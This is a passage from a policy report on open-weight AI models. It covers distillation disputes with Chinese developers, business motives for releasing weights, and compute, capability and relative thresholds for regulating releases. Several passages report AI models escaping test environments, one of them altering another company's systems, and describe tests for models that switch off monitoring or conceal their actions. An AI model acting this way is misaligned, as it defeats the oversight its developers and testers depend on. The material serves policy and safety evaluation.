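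Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, which saw the letter, and had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it reported the story on 25 June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to curb China's progress and said that the whole industry distils. Some weeks later, American officials made the same charge about Kimi K3, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry issued an official denial. It said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

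Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the US government to act against them, so it has an interest in its accusations being believed. But it also has the account records, and its description of the methods is detailed enough to be hard to dismiss. American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September. The ministry mainly argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. That timing does not rule out copying, because a developer can copy models other than the newest one and can collect answers for months while its own model is still in training. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were not Anthropic's strongest models.

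It is much less certain how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. In its own experiments, Anthropic got significant gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these companies had taken. Lambert is more sceptical in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). He thinks distillation helps Chinese developers score well on benchmarks but is "not a panacea", and that cutting it off would not decide how open and closed models compare.

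The list of accused companies gives Lambert some support. Anthropic named seven companies, and six are among the eleven developers nearest the open frontier. The seventh, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude but is still far from the frontier. Tencent, which is not on the list, has the second-best open-weight model. This is weak evidence, because Tencent may have copied another company's model or escaped notice. Still, copying was evidently not enough for SenseTime. The student model has to be strong already, as Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, and most of the money goes into training it to that point.

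The data for distillation, at least, is cheap. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which resellers give Chinese customers, including students, programmers and hobbyists, access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. The resellers save some of the conversations and sell them to model developers. A company with enough chips to train a large model can therefore buy part of its training data without running its own distillation campaign, which makes it easier for new companies to catch up with the current followers.

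### Why a developer gives the weights away

In a March 2024 interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that if he had a leading model, publishing it "would very likely be irrational". He thought it was "the laggards who might do that instead". Moonshot's models were closed then, but sixteen months later the company published Kimi K2. In August 2025 Yang said that publishing the weights did not improve the model but could bring in customers. For instance, a start-up that wanted to sell a legal assistant could train one on top of K2.

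Companies that foreigners hesitate to trust with their data have the most to gain abroad from releasing their models' weights. A European bank that refuses to send documents to a server in Beijing may still be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. The strategy has worked for Chinese companies, whose open-weight models rose from 1.2 percent of use on OpenRouter in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later.

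A shortage of chips is the most disputed motive for releasing weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights would let other companies' data centres serve the customers Moonshot could not. US chip rules make releasing weights more attractive to Chinese developers, though Chan does not think the rules fully explain why they do it.

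Kotasthane and colleagues reject the shortage explanation. They report that Chinese cloud companies have idle chips, and argue that if shortage were the motive, the companies with the fewest chips would publish the most models. Alibaba, which has the most chips in China, has published the most, and Meta published Llama while holding one of the world's largest stocks of chips. This evidence refutes shortage as a general cause. But idle chips at a cloud company don't help a start-up that has not rented them, and the paused subscriptions are good evidence that Moonshot really was short. Alibaba has also begun to keep some of its flagships closed, as the shortage theory predicts for a company able to serve its own customers.

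Alibaba publishes for a different reason, to sell cloud computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for training and running models, and Alibaba rents out the machines for both. Its cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, which Kotasthane and colleagues attribute in significant part to developers who build on free Qwen models. By contrast, Tsai says, companies that only make models struggle to earn anything from open ones. Amazon, Tencent and Baidu also run clouds. Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains from almost any popular open-weight model, whoever made it. These companies can keep publishing as long as the models bring in other business.

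Companies without a cloud business have to persuade investors. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese open developers need to be seen keeping up with the frontier to raise money and win users, and that this is one reason they care so much about benchmarks. Releasing a strong model for free is good publicity for a little-known company and helps with hiring, because researchers like others to see and use their work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that contributing to open source "earns us respect". The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* (May 2026) reports that, according to Moonshot technicians, their research team favoured open releases but their marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed ones.

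A weaker company may also release a model openly to hurt a stronger one. If a free model is good enough for most business tasks, even if it is no better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, those companies have to charge less and have less to spend on their next models.

The Chinese government encourages openness but has left itself free to change course. It has promoted open-source code since its 2021 five-year plan, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai. The Strategist notes that the Chinese slogan is broad enough to cover chip designs, data and research, so it does not commit anyone to publishing the weights of a leading model. A statement from the same conference asked governments to respect companies' own choices about intellectual property. Reuters reported that month that officials had met developers privately to discuss limiting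 foreign access to the developers' best models.

### Why the leading closed companies don't follow

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for new models largely by selling access to the current ones. If they published the weights, any host could offer the same model without having paid for the training. According to Alderson, hosted open-weight models usually cost less than a tenth as much as frontier closed models. Publishing the weights would also make distillation easy, since competitors would need no fake accounts and face no limits on what they could extract. Investors already worry about distillation through hosted access: Osmonbekov (2026) describes the alleged Alibaba campaign as a cheaper way to narrow the gap than stealing servers or smuggling chips.

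The companies also have safety reasons to withhold the weights of their strongest models. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models from the general public even as a service, because of what they can do in cyberattacks, and publishing the weights would end that restriction. Since commercial and safety reasons both favor withholding the weights, outsiders can't easily tell how much each one matters. OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models, but these are weaker than the ones they sell.

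Yang's remark about laggards describes the pattern well. A company with the best model earns more by keeping it closed, while a company some months behind may gain more in customers, reputation or cloud sales by giving its model away. An open developer that caught up with the leaders would then have a strong reason to stop publishing its models. This makes the group of companies releasing the strongest open models less stable than it would be if only training costs determined who was in it.

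### The leaders in 2023, 2025 and 2026

The table compares the developers of the strongest open-weight models at three dates. The last row uses the three-month limit from the December 2026 ranking, and the first two rows are based on the models' standing at the time.

| Date | Leading open developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Meta (United States), Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), MosaicML (United States) | Llama 2, Falcon, MPT |
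| January 2025 | DeepSeek (China), Meta (United States), Alibaba (China) | V3 and R1, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 |
| December 2026 | Moonshot (China), Tencent (China), Amazon (United States) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4, Ergo |

Each row could arguably include one or two more companies, such as the French company Mistral in January 2025. But the number is small every time, and none of the three leaders in December 2026 appears in an earlier row. DeepSeek came closest to appearing in both, missing the December 2026 row by one point. The leaders' home countries have changed too. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 many Chinese laboratories built their models on Meta's Llama.

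Their study also shows how much the group of leading developers can change in a year. It lists the 25 open-weight models that scored highest on 4 December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers and vote. Seven developers made all 25: Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meituan from China, Mistral from France, and OpenAI. A year later, eleven developers were within six months of the open frontier, and only four of them (Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had been on the 2025 list. The other seven included Tencent and Amazon.

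Part of this difference comes from the method, since users' votes and test scores favour different models, and a developer with many versions of one model can crowd others off a list of 25. Most of the companies that moved up in 2026 had also been just behind the leaders for some time. Meinhardt and colleagues had already counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that published powerful models, including Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax.

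### Companies that stopped, came back or joined

Meta has changed its policy on releasing model weights more than once. It gave the first Llama only to approved researchers in February 2023, allowed most companies to use Llama 2 that July, and became the best-known defender of open releases. After Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, Meta did not release the weights of its next series, Muse Spark. It clearly still has the money and staff to train large models, so it stopped releasing its strongest models by choice and could choose to start again.

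Alibaba has switched between open and closed releases faster. It published the weights of its earlier Qwen models but kept Qwen 3.7 closed. On 19 July 2026, days after Xi's speech, it said that Qwen 3.8 would be open, probably because of the speech, according to The Strategist. The weights of a 2.4-trillion-weight version were public by December. But in mid-November Alibaba launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba claims that this model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the decision to keep it closed fits Yang's rule that the company publishes weights when it is behind and withholds them when it has something to sell.

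Baidu moved in the opposite direction. Its chief executive had been among the strongest advocates of closed models in China until June 2025, when the company released Ernie 4.5 openly. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the change partly to competition, since customers had come to expect free models with few conditions. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, releases some models openly but keeps its best image and video generators closed.

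New American developers have also joined. Thinking Machines published its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, and by December a later version was within six months of the open frontier. Amazon's Ergo entered the three-month group on the day its weights came out. In Interconnects, Lambert expected American open-weight models to slowly regain users from early 2027. He also expected Chinese open developers to run into funding trouble as early as the end of 2026, with the effect on their models visible three to nine months later. The December 2026 scores show no such slowdown, but on his timetable it is too early to see one.

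Two other developments could shrink the group. Alderson thinks that rising costs might leave only a handful of Chinese developers, or that the state might merge them into one or two, as it did with train makers. Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to start restricting releases around late 2028, perhaps by delaying them abroad or limiting access to the most capable models. They name three conditions that would make this likely: few companies left in the Chinese market, foreign users who depend on Chinese technology, and models so cheap everywhere that giving them away no longer hurts American competitors. Such a precise date is a guess, but the conditions are more useful because anyone can watch for them.

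### Charging hosts for the weights

Open developers have so far earned little from the companies that host their models. If a model costs 200 million to train and a better one replaces it after six months, its developer has to recover about 33 million a month from a product that others can sell without paying the developer. Investors or other lines of business have covered most of the difference between these developers' costs and their revenue.

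Goldman Sachs expects that Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu could charge cloud platforms a licence fee for hosting their models, a scheme it calls "paid weights". *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) describes this as a way to earn money from wide use without closing the models. Anyone could still download the weights, and only companies that sell access to them would pay.

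Moonshot has already tightened its licence terms. Under the Kimi K2.6 licence, very large commercial users only had to display the model's name in their products. The Kimi K3 licence has a $20 million revenue clause that requires larger hosts to negotiate. DeepSeek has instead loosened its terms, and as long as a strong free alternative exists, it limits what Moonshot can charge.

Charging hosts fees would probably keep the strongest open models coming for longer. A developer with income from hosts has less need to close its next model, and investors have more reason to fund it. Since private users would pay nothing, a government worried about misuse would face much the same releases as before, from developers with more money to continue making them.

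### A small group with changing members

The evidence suggests that only a few companies will lead in open models at any one time. Training costs have risen faster than most developers can follow, and only about three companies led at each of the dates compared. But the group stays small because dozens of companies that could afford to join choose not to. Most of them see no profit in it, or can train a strong model and prefer to sell it. Meta, Google or OpenAI could join quickly by uploading a model they already have.

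The number of companies releasing the strongest models could also fall to zero if the leaders all kept theirs closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. Rules on open releases would then be unnecessary for these models, at least until one company saw an advantage in releasing one. That outcome looks less likely than a continued supply from a few changing sources, because several large companies sell cloud services or chips and the Chinese government gains influence from free models.

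This is a problem for a rule that names companies. If Congress had passed a law in January 2025 to cover open releases by DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, by December 2026 it would have covered none of the three leading open developers. Of the companies it named, Meta had stopped publishing its best models, Alibaba had just closed its newest one, and only DeepSeek was still publishing models near the top.

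A regulator with the power to add names could keep such a list more up to date, but it would have to act very fast. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with a stronger model in just over three months, and Thinking Machines went from its first release to the six-month group in less than five. On 30 November 2026, a regulator would have found no reason in any ranking of open-weight models to add Amazon to the list, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo the next day.

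## Defining the restricted model: compute, capability and comparison with others

A list of named companies goes out of date within months, so a lasting rule has to describe the models it covers, which it can do in three main ways. A fixed compute threshold covers a model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A capability test covers a model that can do something dangerous. A relative threshold compares a model with others that people can already use.

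California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The agency must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover a model, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are useful for any definition of a restricted model, but a rule on open releases also has to cover the dangerous models and exclude the others.

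Five open-weight models make a good test of each approach: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) and Kimi K3 (July 2026). Each was the strongest open-weight model, or close to it, when it came out. Llama is the weakest of the five.

### The compute thresholds in current laws

The European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the text in force, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact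 are equivalent. The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

An open-source developer loses an exemption if its model crosses the line. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four documentation and copyright duties for every developer of a general-purpose model. Open-source developers are exempt from two: keeping a technical file for the authorities, and giving information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, all four duties apply. The developer must also test the model adversarially, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The exemption requires a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution,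 so Kimi K3's revenue clause may disqualify it whatever its training compute.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. Since January 2026, it has applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. New York will use the same definition from 1 January 2027, when its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect. Neither law exempts open-weight models, and both define deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits an open release.

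None of these laws bans the release of a model above its threshold. The first version of New York's law barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendments removed this ban. The thresholds now mostly determine which developers must assess risks and publish documents. A badly placed threshold therefore means some paperwork for a harmless developer, but under a rule on releases it could prevent that developer from releasing its model.

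### Estimating the compute of real models

A common formula estimates training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. In a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the weights that a token passes through.

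DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10^24. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on almost the same amount of text, but the total is more than ten times as high because the model uses all 405 billion weights for every token.

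| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | V3's, plus reasoning training | about 3.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
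| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | – | – | If over 16 trillion tokens | If over 160 trillion tokens |

The figure for R1 assumes that DeepSeek's chips did as much work per hour in the reasoning stage as in V3's original training. The reasoning stage took about 5 percent as many chip-hours.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion active weights, and NVIDIA (2026) lists the same number. Each training token therefore takes about 6.24 × 10^11 operations, so K3 would cross the EU line at about 16 trillion tokens. Training on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 did, would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3 percent below the line. K3 is almost certainly above it, because Moonshot needed only slightly more data than it used for K2, or some further training, to cross it.

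K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to cross California's threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times as many as K2 used. Its initial training alone is therefore unlikely to have crossed it, but spending figures leave some doubt. At V3's rate, 10^26 operations cost about $170 million. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a figure of 200 million (presumably dollars) for a frontier model. If Moonshot had spent all of that on counted training at V3's rate, K3 would be over the threshold, though some of the money probably went on experiments, staff or less efficient stages. Even so, the strongest open-weight models may soon cross 10^26 operations if they haven't already.

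Of the four models with known training compute, the EU threshold covers only Llama, the weakest, and leaves out V3, R1 and K2. Moving the threshold would not help, since any threshold low enough to cover K2 also covers Llama. The California threshold covers none of the four. This keeps the law narrow, but a rule on open releases that used the same threshold would be nearly useless if models like R1 were the concern.

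The Commission's power to designate individual models could correct some of the EU's mistakes. But for an open release, designation would have to come before the upload, when the Commission may know little about the model.

### Why compute has become a weaker guide

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance when it wrote its own compute threshold in January 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. This is fair for models of similar age and design, since more training usually makes a model better. Developers also plan their compute budgets before training begins. A compute threshold therefore meets California's first two standards, advance knowledge and simplicity, better than any alternative.

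Compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability partly because model designs improve. Moonshot reports in its model card that K3's architecture is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so K3 should need roughly 40 percent as much compute to reach the same level. Two improvements of that size would cut the compute needed to 16 percent, and three to about 6 percent. After three, models under a threshold of 10^25 could be as strong as those that once needed 1.6 × 10^26. The efficiency figure is Moonshot's estimate for its own design, but the comparison of V3 with Llama also shows that designs are becoming more efficient.

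Distillation also weakens the link, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from the compute that went into that model. California's definition counts the compute for the developer's own training and later modifications, but does not mention the compute used to train the stronger model. The first version of New York's law also covered models that developers had distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendments removed this clause.

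The clause would have been hard to enforce anyway. DeepSeek estimated that V3 cost $5.6 million to train, just above the limit, but a regulator would also have had to prove that DeepSeek used a frontier model as a teacher, and that training the teacher had taken more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute. A company can hide the source of its training data, and the teacher's owner may not publish how much compute it used.

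Later training stages can also add a lot of capability for little compute, as they did between V3 and R1. These stages have since grown. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes how Moonshot trained K3 to work as an agent in 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where a model can practise tasks. California's definition includes this kind of training, but the simple formula does not capture it well, because a model generates many attempts that use compute but may not improve it.

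Some of a model's ability depends on compute that training thresholds don't count. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot separates the compute a developer uses before deployment from the compute it uses afterwards, for instance on longer reasoning. K3 has three levels of reasoning effort, and anyone running it can choose the highest. Two people with the same weights can therefore get quite different performance.

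Outsiders also struggle to check compute figures. Before Moonshot published K3's weights, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active weights, less than half the real figure. On that estimate, K3 would have crossed the EU line after training on 33 trillion tokens instead of 16 trillion. Once the weights are public, anyone can count them, but they don't reveal how many tokens the developer used. So compute does badly on California's third standard, at least before a release, when a regulator has to rely on the developer's records.

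### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability test measures what a model can do, however its developer trained it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk could supply the list of abilities to test for. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. SB 53 requires developers to assess these risks, and a rule on releases could use the same definition to decide which models to hold back.

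Each ability needs its own kind of test. For cyberattacks, testers can give a model tools and vulnerable software and count the working attacks it produces, as in the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3. For biology, experts can grade the model's answers to laboratory questions, or compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. The comparison is slow and expensive, but it comes closer to measuring how much the model adds to what people can already do. To test for loss of control, researchers check whether a model leaves its test environment, switches off monitoring or conceals what it has done.

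There is already some evidence of each risk in open-weight models, though it is uneven. Tech Policy Press reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's system. It also reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, after its guardrails had been removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but only an expert could judge whether the instructions would work.

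#### Testing the model an attacker would have

Closed developers can reasonably include their filters when they test a model, because customers can't get the model without them, whereas a downloaded copy of Moonshot's K3 has no such external filters. Closed developers' filters may even affect ordinary benchmark scores. Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark has 80 tasks, some of them about cybersecurity. According to K3's model card, Claude Fable 5 refused or fell back in 14 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards stopped it in ten.

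A useful test of an open-weight model starts with the bare weights. The testers train away the refusals and fine-tune the model further on specialised material, such as examples of successful attacks. They then give it good tools and plenty of time to reason. OpenAI did much of this before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. It trained versions of the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and compared them with its closed model o3 and with other open-weight models.

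Testing only the original version would also miss the damage that fine-tuning can accidentally do to safeguards. Testing the modified version may not be enough either, since Özcan and colleagues cite research in which standard evaluations often failed to detect such damage.

The testers must also decide how much effort to put in. With unlimited data and computing, they could make almost any model dangerous, since they would in effect be training a new one. A sensible limit is what a plausible attacker could afford, well below the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. A limit of a few hundred dollars would cover the removal of refusals but few serious attempts to add new skills. A limit of several million dollars would catch more models, but many of them would be dangerous mainly because of skills the testers had added.

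Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but if testers remove them first, the result applies to the version that misusers would run. A model that remains harmless in that state is a good candidate for open release. Some opponents of testing argue that removable safeguards make it pointless for open-weight models. Tech Policy Press replies that users can sometimes remove closed models' safeguards too, and that this is no reason to exempt a model from testing.

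#### Who would run the tests

Developers have the weights, the hardware and the best knowledge of their own models, but they also want to release those models. New York's original law required large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. Cooley reports that the amendments removed this requirement, and large developers must now disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes that developers assess each model under the oversight of a government or industry body. High-risk models would be available only to vetted researchers, while low-risk models would remain open to everyone.

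The US government does not fill this role for open-weight models. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary review framework for AI models but did not publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework apparently leaves out open weights. Outside testers can also cause accidents. According to Tech Policy Press, a mistake by the testing company Irregular let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta said it planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

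Testers also need to be able to modify a model before its weights are released. Moonshot AI first offered K3 through its own service, and its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, outsiders could use the model but could not remove its safeguards or retrain it as they liked. A proper test before release would require Moonshot to share the weights privately or let testers work on its machines.

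#### How a capability test would sort the models

Llama 3.1 405B would probably pass a capability test, although it is above the EU's compute threshold. V3, R1 and K2 are stronger but would probably pass too, at least if a model failed only if it could give expert-level help with a weapon or carry out a cyberattack unaided. It is unclear whether K3 would pass. Its model card compares it with the best closed models on dozens of benchmarks for coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but none measures help with biological weapons. GLM-5.3 might fail the cyber part, even though K3.1 Pro is stronger overall.

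Such a test can still be wrong in two ways. Testers may miss an ability that users discover months later. They may also fail a model for a skill that mostly helps defenders, since finding a flaw in a program is also the first step in fixing it. A regulator would have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed danger, depending on how bad the danger is.

A fixed capability level will also cover more developers as training gets cheaper. The test would still pick out the right models, but the rule would no longer apply to only a few developers. California's legislature expected something similar in SB 53, which notes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation.

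### Comparing a model with those already available

A new model adds little danger, or "marginal risk", if people can already download an equally capable one. Just Security points out that marginal risk also depends on who uses the model, because a state with its own powerful closed models gains little from another open release, while a small group without them may gain a lot.

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built a comparison of this kind into its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created the first US export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and certain allies. It exempted all open weights. BIS thought the benefits of open releases outweighed their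 risks at the time, although the rule's introduction warned that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction.

The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. There is no reason to steal the weights of a model that is weaker than a free one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the exemption applied even to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was in effect the larger of 10^26 and the compute used to train the biggest open-weight model. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, was too small to raise it. If a company had later released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model at 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as the threshold's ability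 to "float upwards".

But BIS measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. By that measure, Llama 3.1 405B was about eleven times as powerful as DeepSeek-R1, which came out a week after the rule and was better at reasoning. A relative threshold that compares models by compute therefore has the same weakness as a fixed one.

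The comparison was never tested in practice. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the criteria. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

#### The EU code's reference models

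The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as voluntary guidance on complying with the AI Act, instead lets developers who follow it do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must have good grounds to consider the reference model's risks acceptable, normally because that model has been through a full assessment, and must know enough about how that model works and what safeguards it has. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, create no materially new way of causing harm, and have no known difference in its design or safeguards that would raise the risk.

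These conditions make the comparison harder to exploit than the one in the Diffusion Rule. A rival's model does not count as a safe reference just because it can be downloaded. A developer would also struggle to justify an open release by citing its own closed model with the same weights, because the comparison takes safeguards into account, including the closed version's filters. The model stays in the systemic-risk class, so a successful comparison reduces the developer's work but does not end its duties.

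#### What happens when the baseline moves

A rule on open releases could permit any model no more dangerous than the best one already available. This would avoid pointless bans, but one release outside the regulator's control would raise the limit for everyone. If a Chinese developer published a model that could design a pathogen, American developers could lawfully publish models equally good at designing one. This may be reasonable if the harm is already done, but less so if the first model is hard to run or its host takes it down within a week.

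A rule that allows small improvements over the best open-weight model can also fail, because the improvements add up. If each release could exceed that model by up to five points on the Progress Index, seven releases in a row could raise the open frontier by 35 points without breaking the rule. That is more than the 31-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model in December 2026. To prevent this, a regulator could keep the baseline fixed for a year, or use only models that have passed a test as the baseline.

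SB 53 also limits the comparison by excluding publicly accessible information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if the information is available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not another AI model, to show that its model adds nothing new. As a result, the baseline does not rise when someone publishes a stronger model.

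### Why a top-few rule always covers someone

The simplest relative threshold would restrict the three best open-weight models, or the models of the three leading developers. It would follow the open frontier automatically and could never cover more than three companies, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants a narrow rule. But a ranking doesn't measure danger, so the rule would restrict the top models even if none of them could hurt anybody.

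A top-three rule in mid-2023 would have covered Llama 2, Falcon and MPT. Such a rule would also have covered each of the five test models at release, except possibly Kimi K2. Four of those five would probably pass a capability test. The rule would continue to restrict three models even if AI progress stopped and every model proved harmless.

The rule also misses dangerous models when more than three developers have them. If ten developers had models that could carry out serious cyberattacks, a top-three rule would leave seven of those developers unrestricted, and an attacker would need only one of their models. In December 2026 such a rule would have left out Z.ai, even though its GLM-5.3 had led the October cyber tests.

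Rankings also make coverage unpredictable, because each developer's position depends on what the others do. If Tencent's Hy4 was already available at the end of November, DeepSeek and Baidu shared third place until Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. After that, a top-three rule would have covered neither of them, although their models had not changed. A developer planning a model months ahead could not know whether the rule would apply, so the definition fails the first of California's standards. It also gives developers a reason to wait until three rivals have released better models, or to deliberately do badly on the ranking tests.

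The EU defines its systemic-risk class both by comparison with other models and by a fixed threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The European Commission describes the class as the most advanced models at a given time and says that a handful of companies make them. If the Commission kept raising the threshold so that only the newest models crossed it, a model could leave the class without becoming any safer. If the threshold stayed at 10^25, the class would grow as more companies could afford the tens of millions of euros that such a model costs.

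### Using the three together

A rule could use each kind of threshold for the purpose it suits best. A compute threshold could determine which developers must notify the regulator, since developers know their compute budgets in advance. A capability test, run without safeguards, could determine which models to restrict. A comparison with models that have already passed could exempt most new releases from a full test. NTIA, the US agency that advised against restricting open weights in 2024, proposed part of this approach. Under its proposal, the government would collect evidence about open-weight models, compare it with set thresholds and track how far these models trail closed ones.

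To include Kimi K2, the compute threshold could be no higher than about 3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost roughly $5 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. Many more companies can spend that much than can reach the open frontier, and the threshold would have to fall every year as designs improved. Most companies above it would only have to send in a form and perhaps some test results, while the restriction itself would apply to the few models that failed the tests.

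## Defining the restricted party: developers, modifiers and hosts

A law that defines which models are restricted must also define who is responsible for a release. This is easy for Kimi K3, because Moonshot trained, named and uploaded the model. But often one company trains the original weights, a second modifies them, a third uploads a compressed copy, and a host stores the file.

A law could define covered developers by size, name or country, or it could cover anyone who releases a covered model. The table applies these four tests to five hard cases, assuming that the model in each case meets the law's definition.

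| Case | Size | Named list | Country (China) | Act of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up with little revenue publishes a top model | Missed | Missed until someone adds it | Covered only if Chinese | Covered |
| A Chinese company publishes through a foreign affiliate | Covered if affiliates count | Covered if the list includes affiliates | Covered if ownership counts | Covered |
| A city further trains a Chinese model and publishes it | Probably missed | Missed | Depends on whether the base model's origin counts | Covered unless the law exempts modifiers |
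| A small laboratory distils a large model into a small one | Missed | Missed | Covered only if the laboratory is Chinese | Covered |
| Someone leaks a closed model's weights | Reaches a large developer, not the leaker | Reaches a listed developer, not the leaker | Reaches a Chinese developer, not the leaker | Reaches the leaker, if anyone can find them |

### Company size

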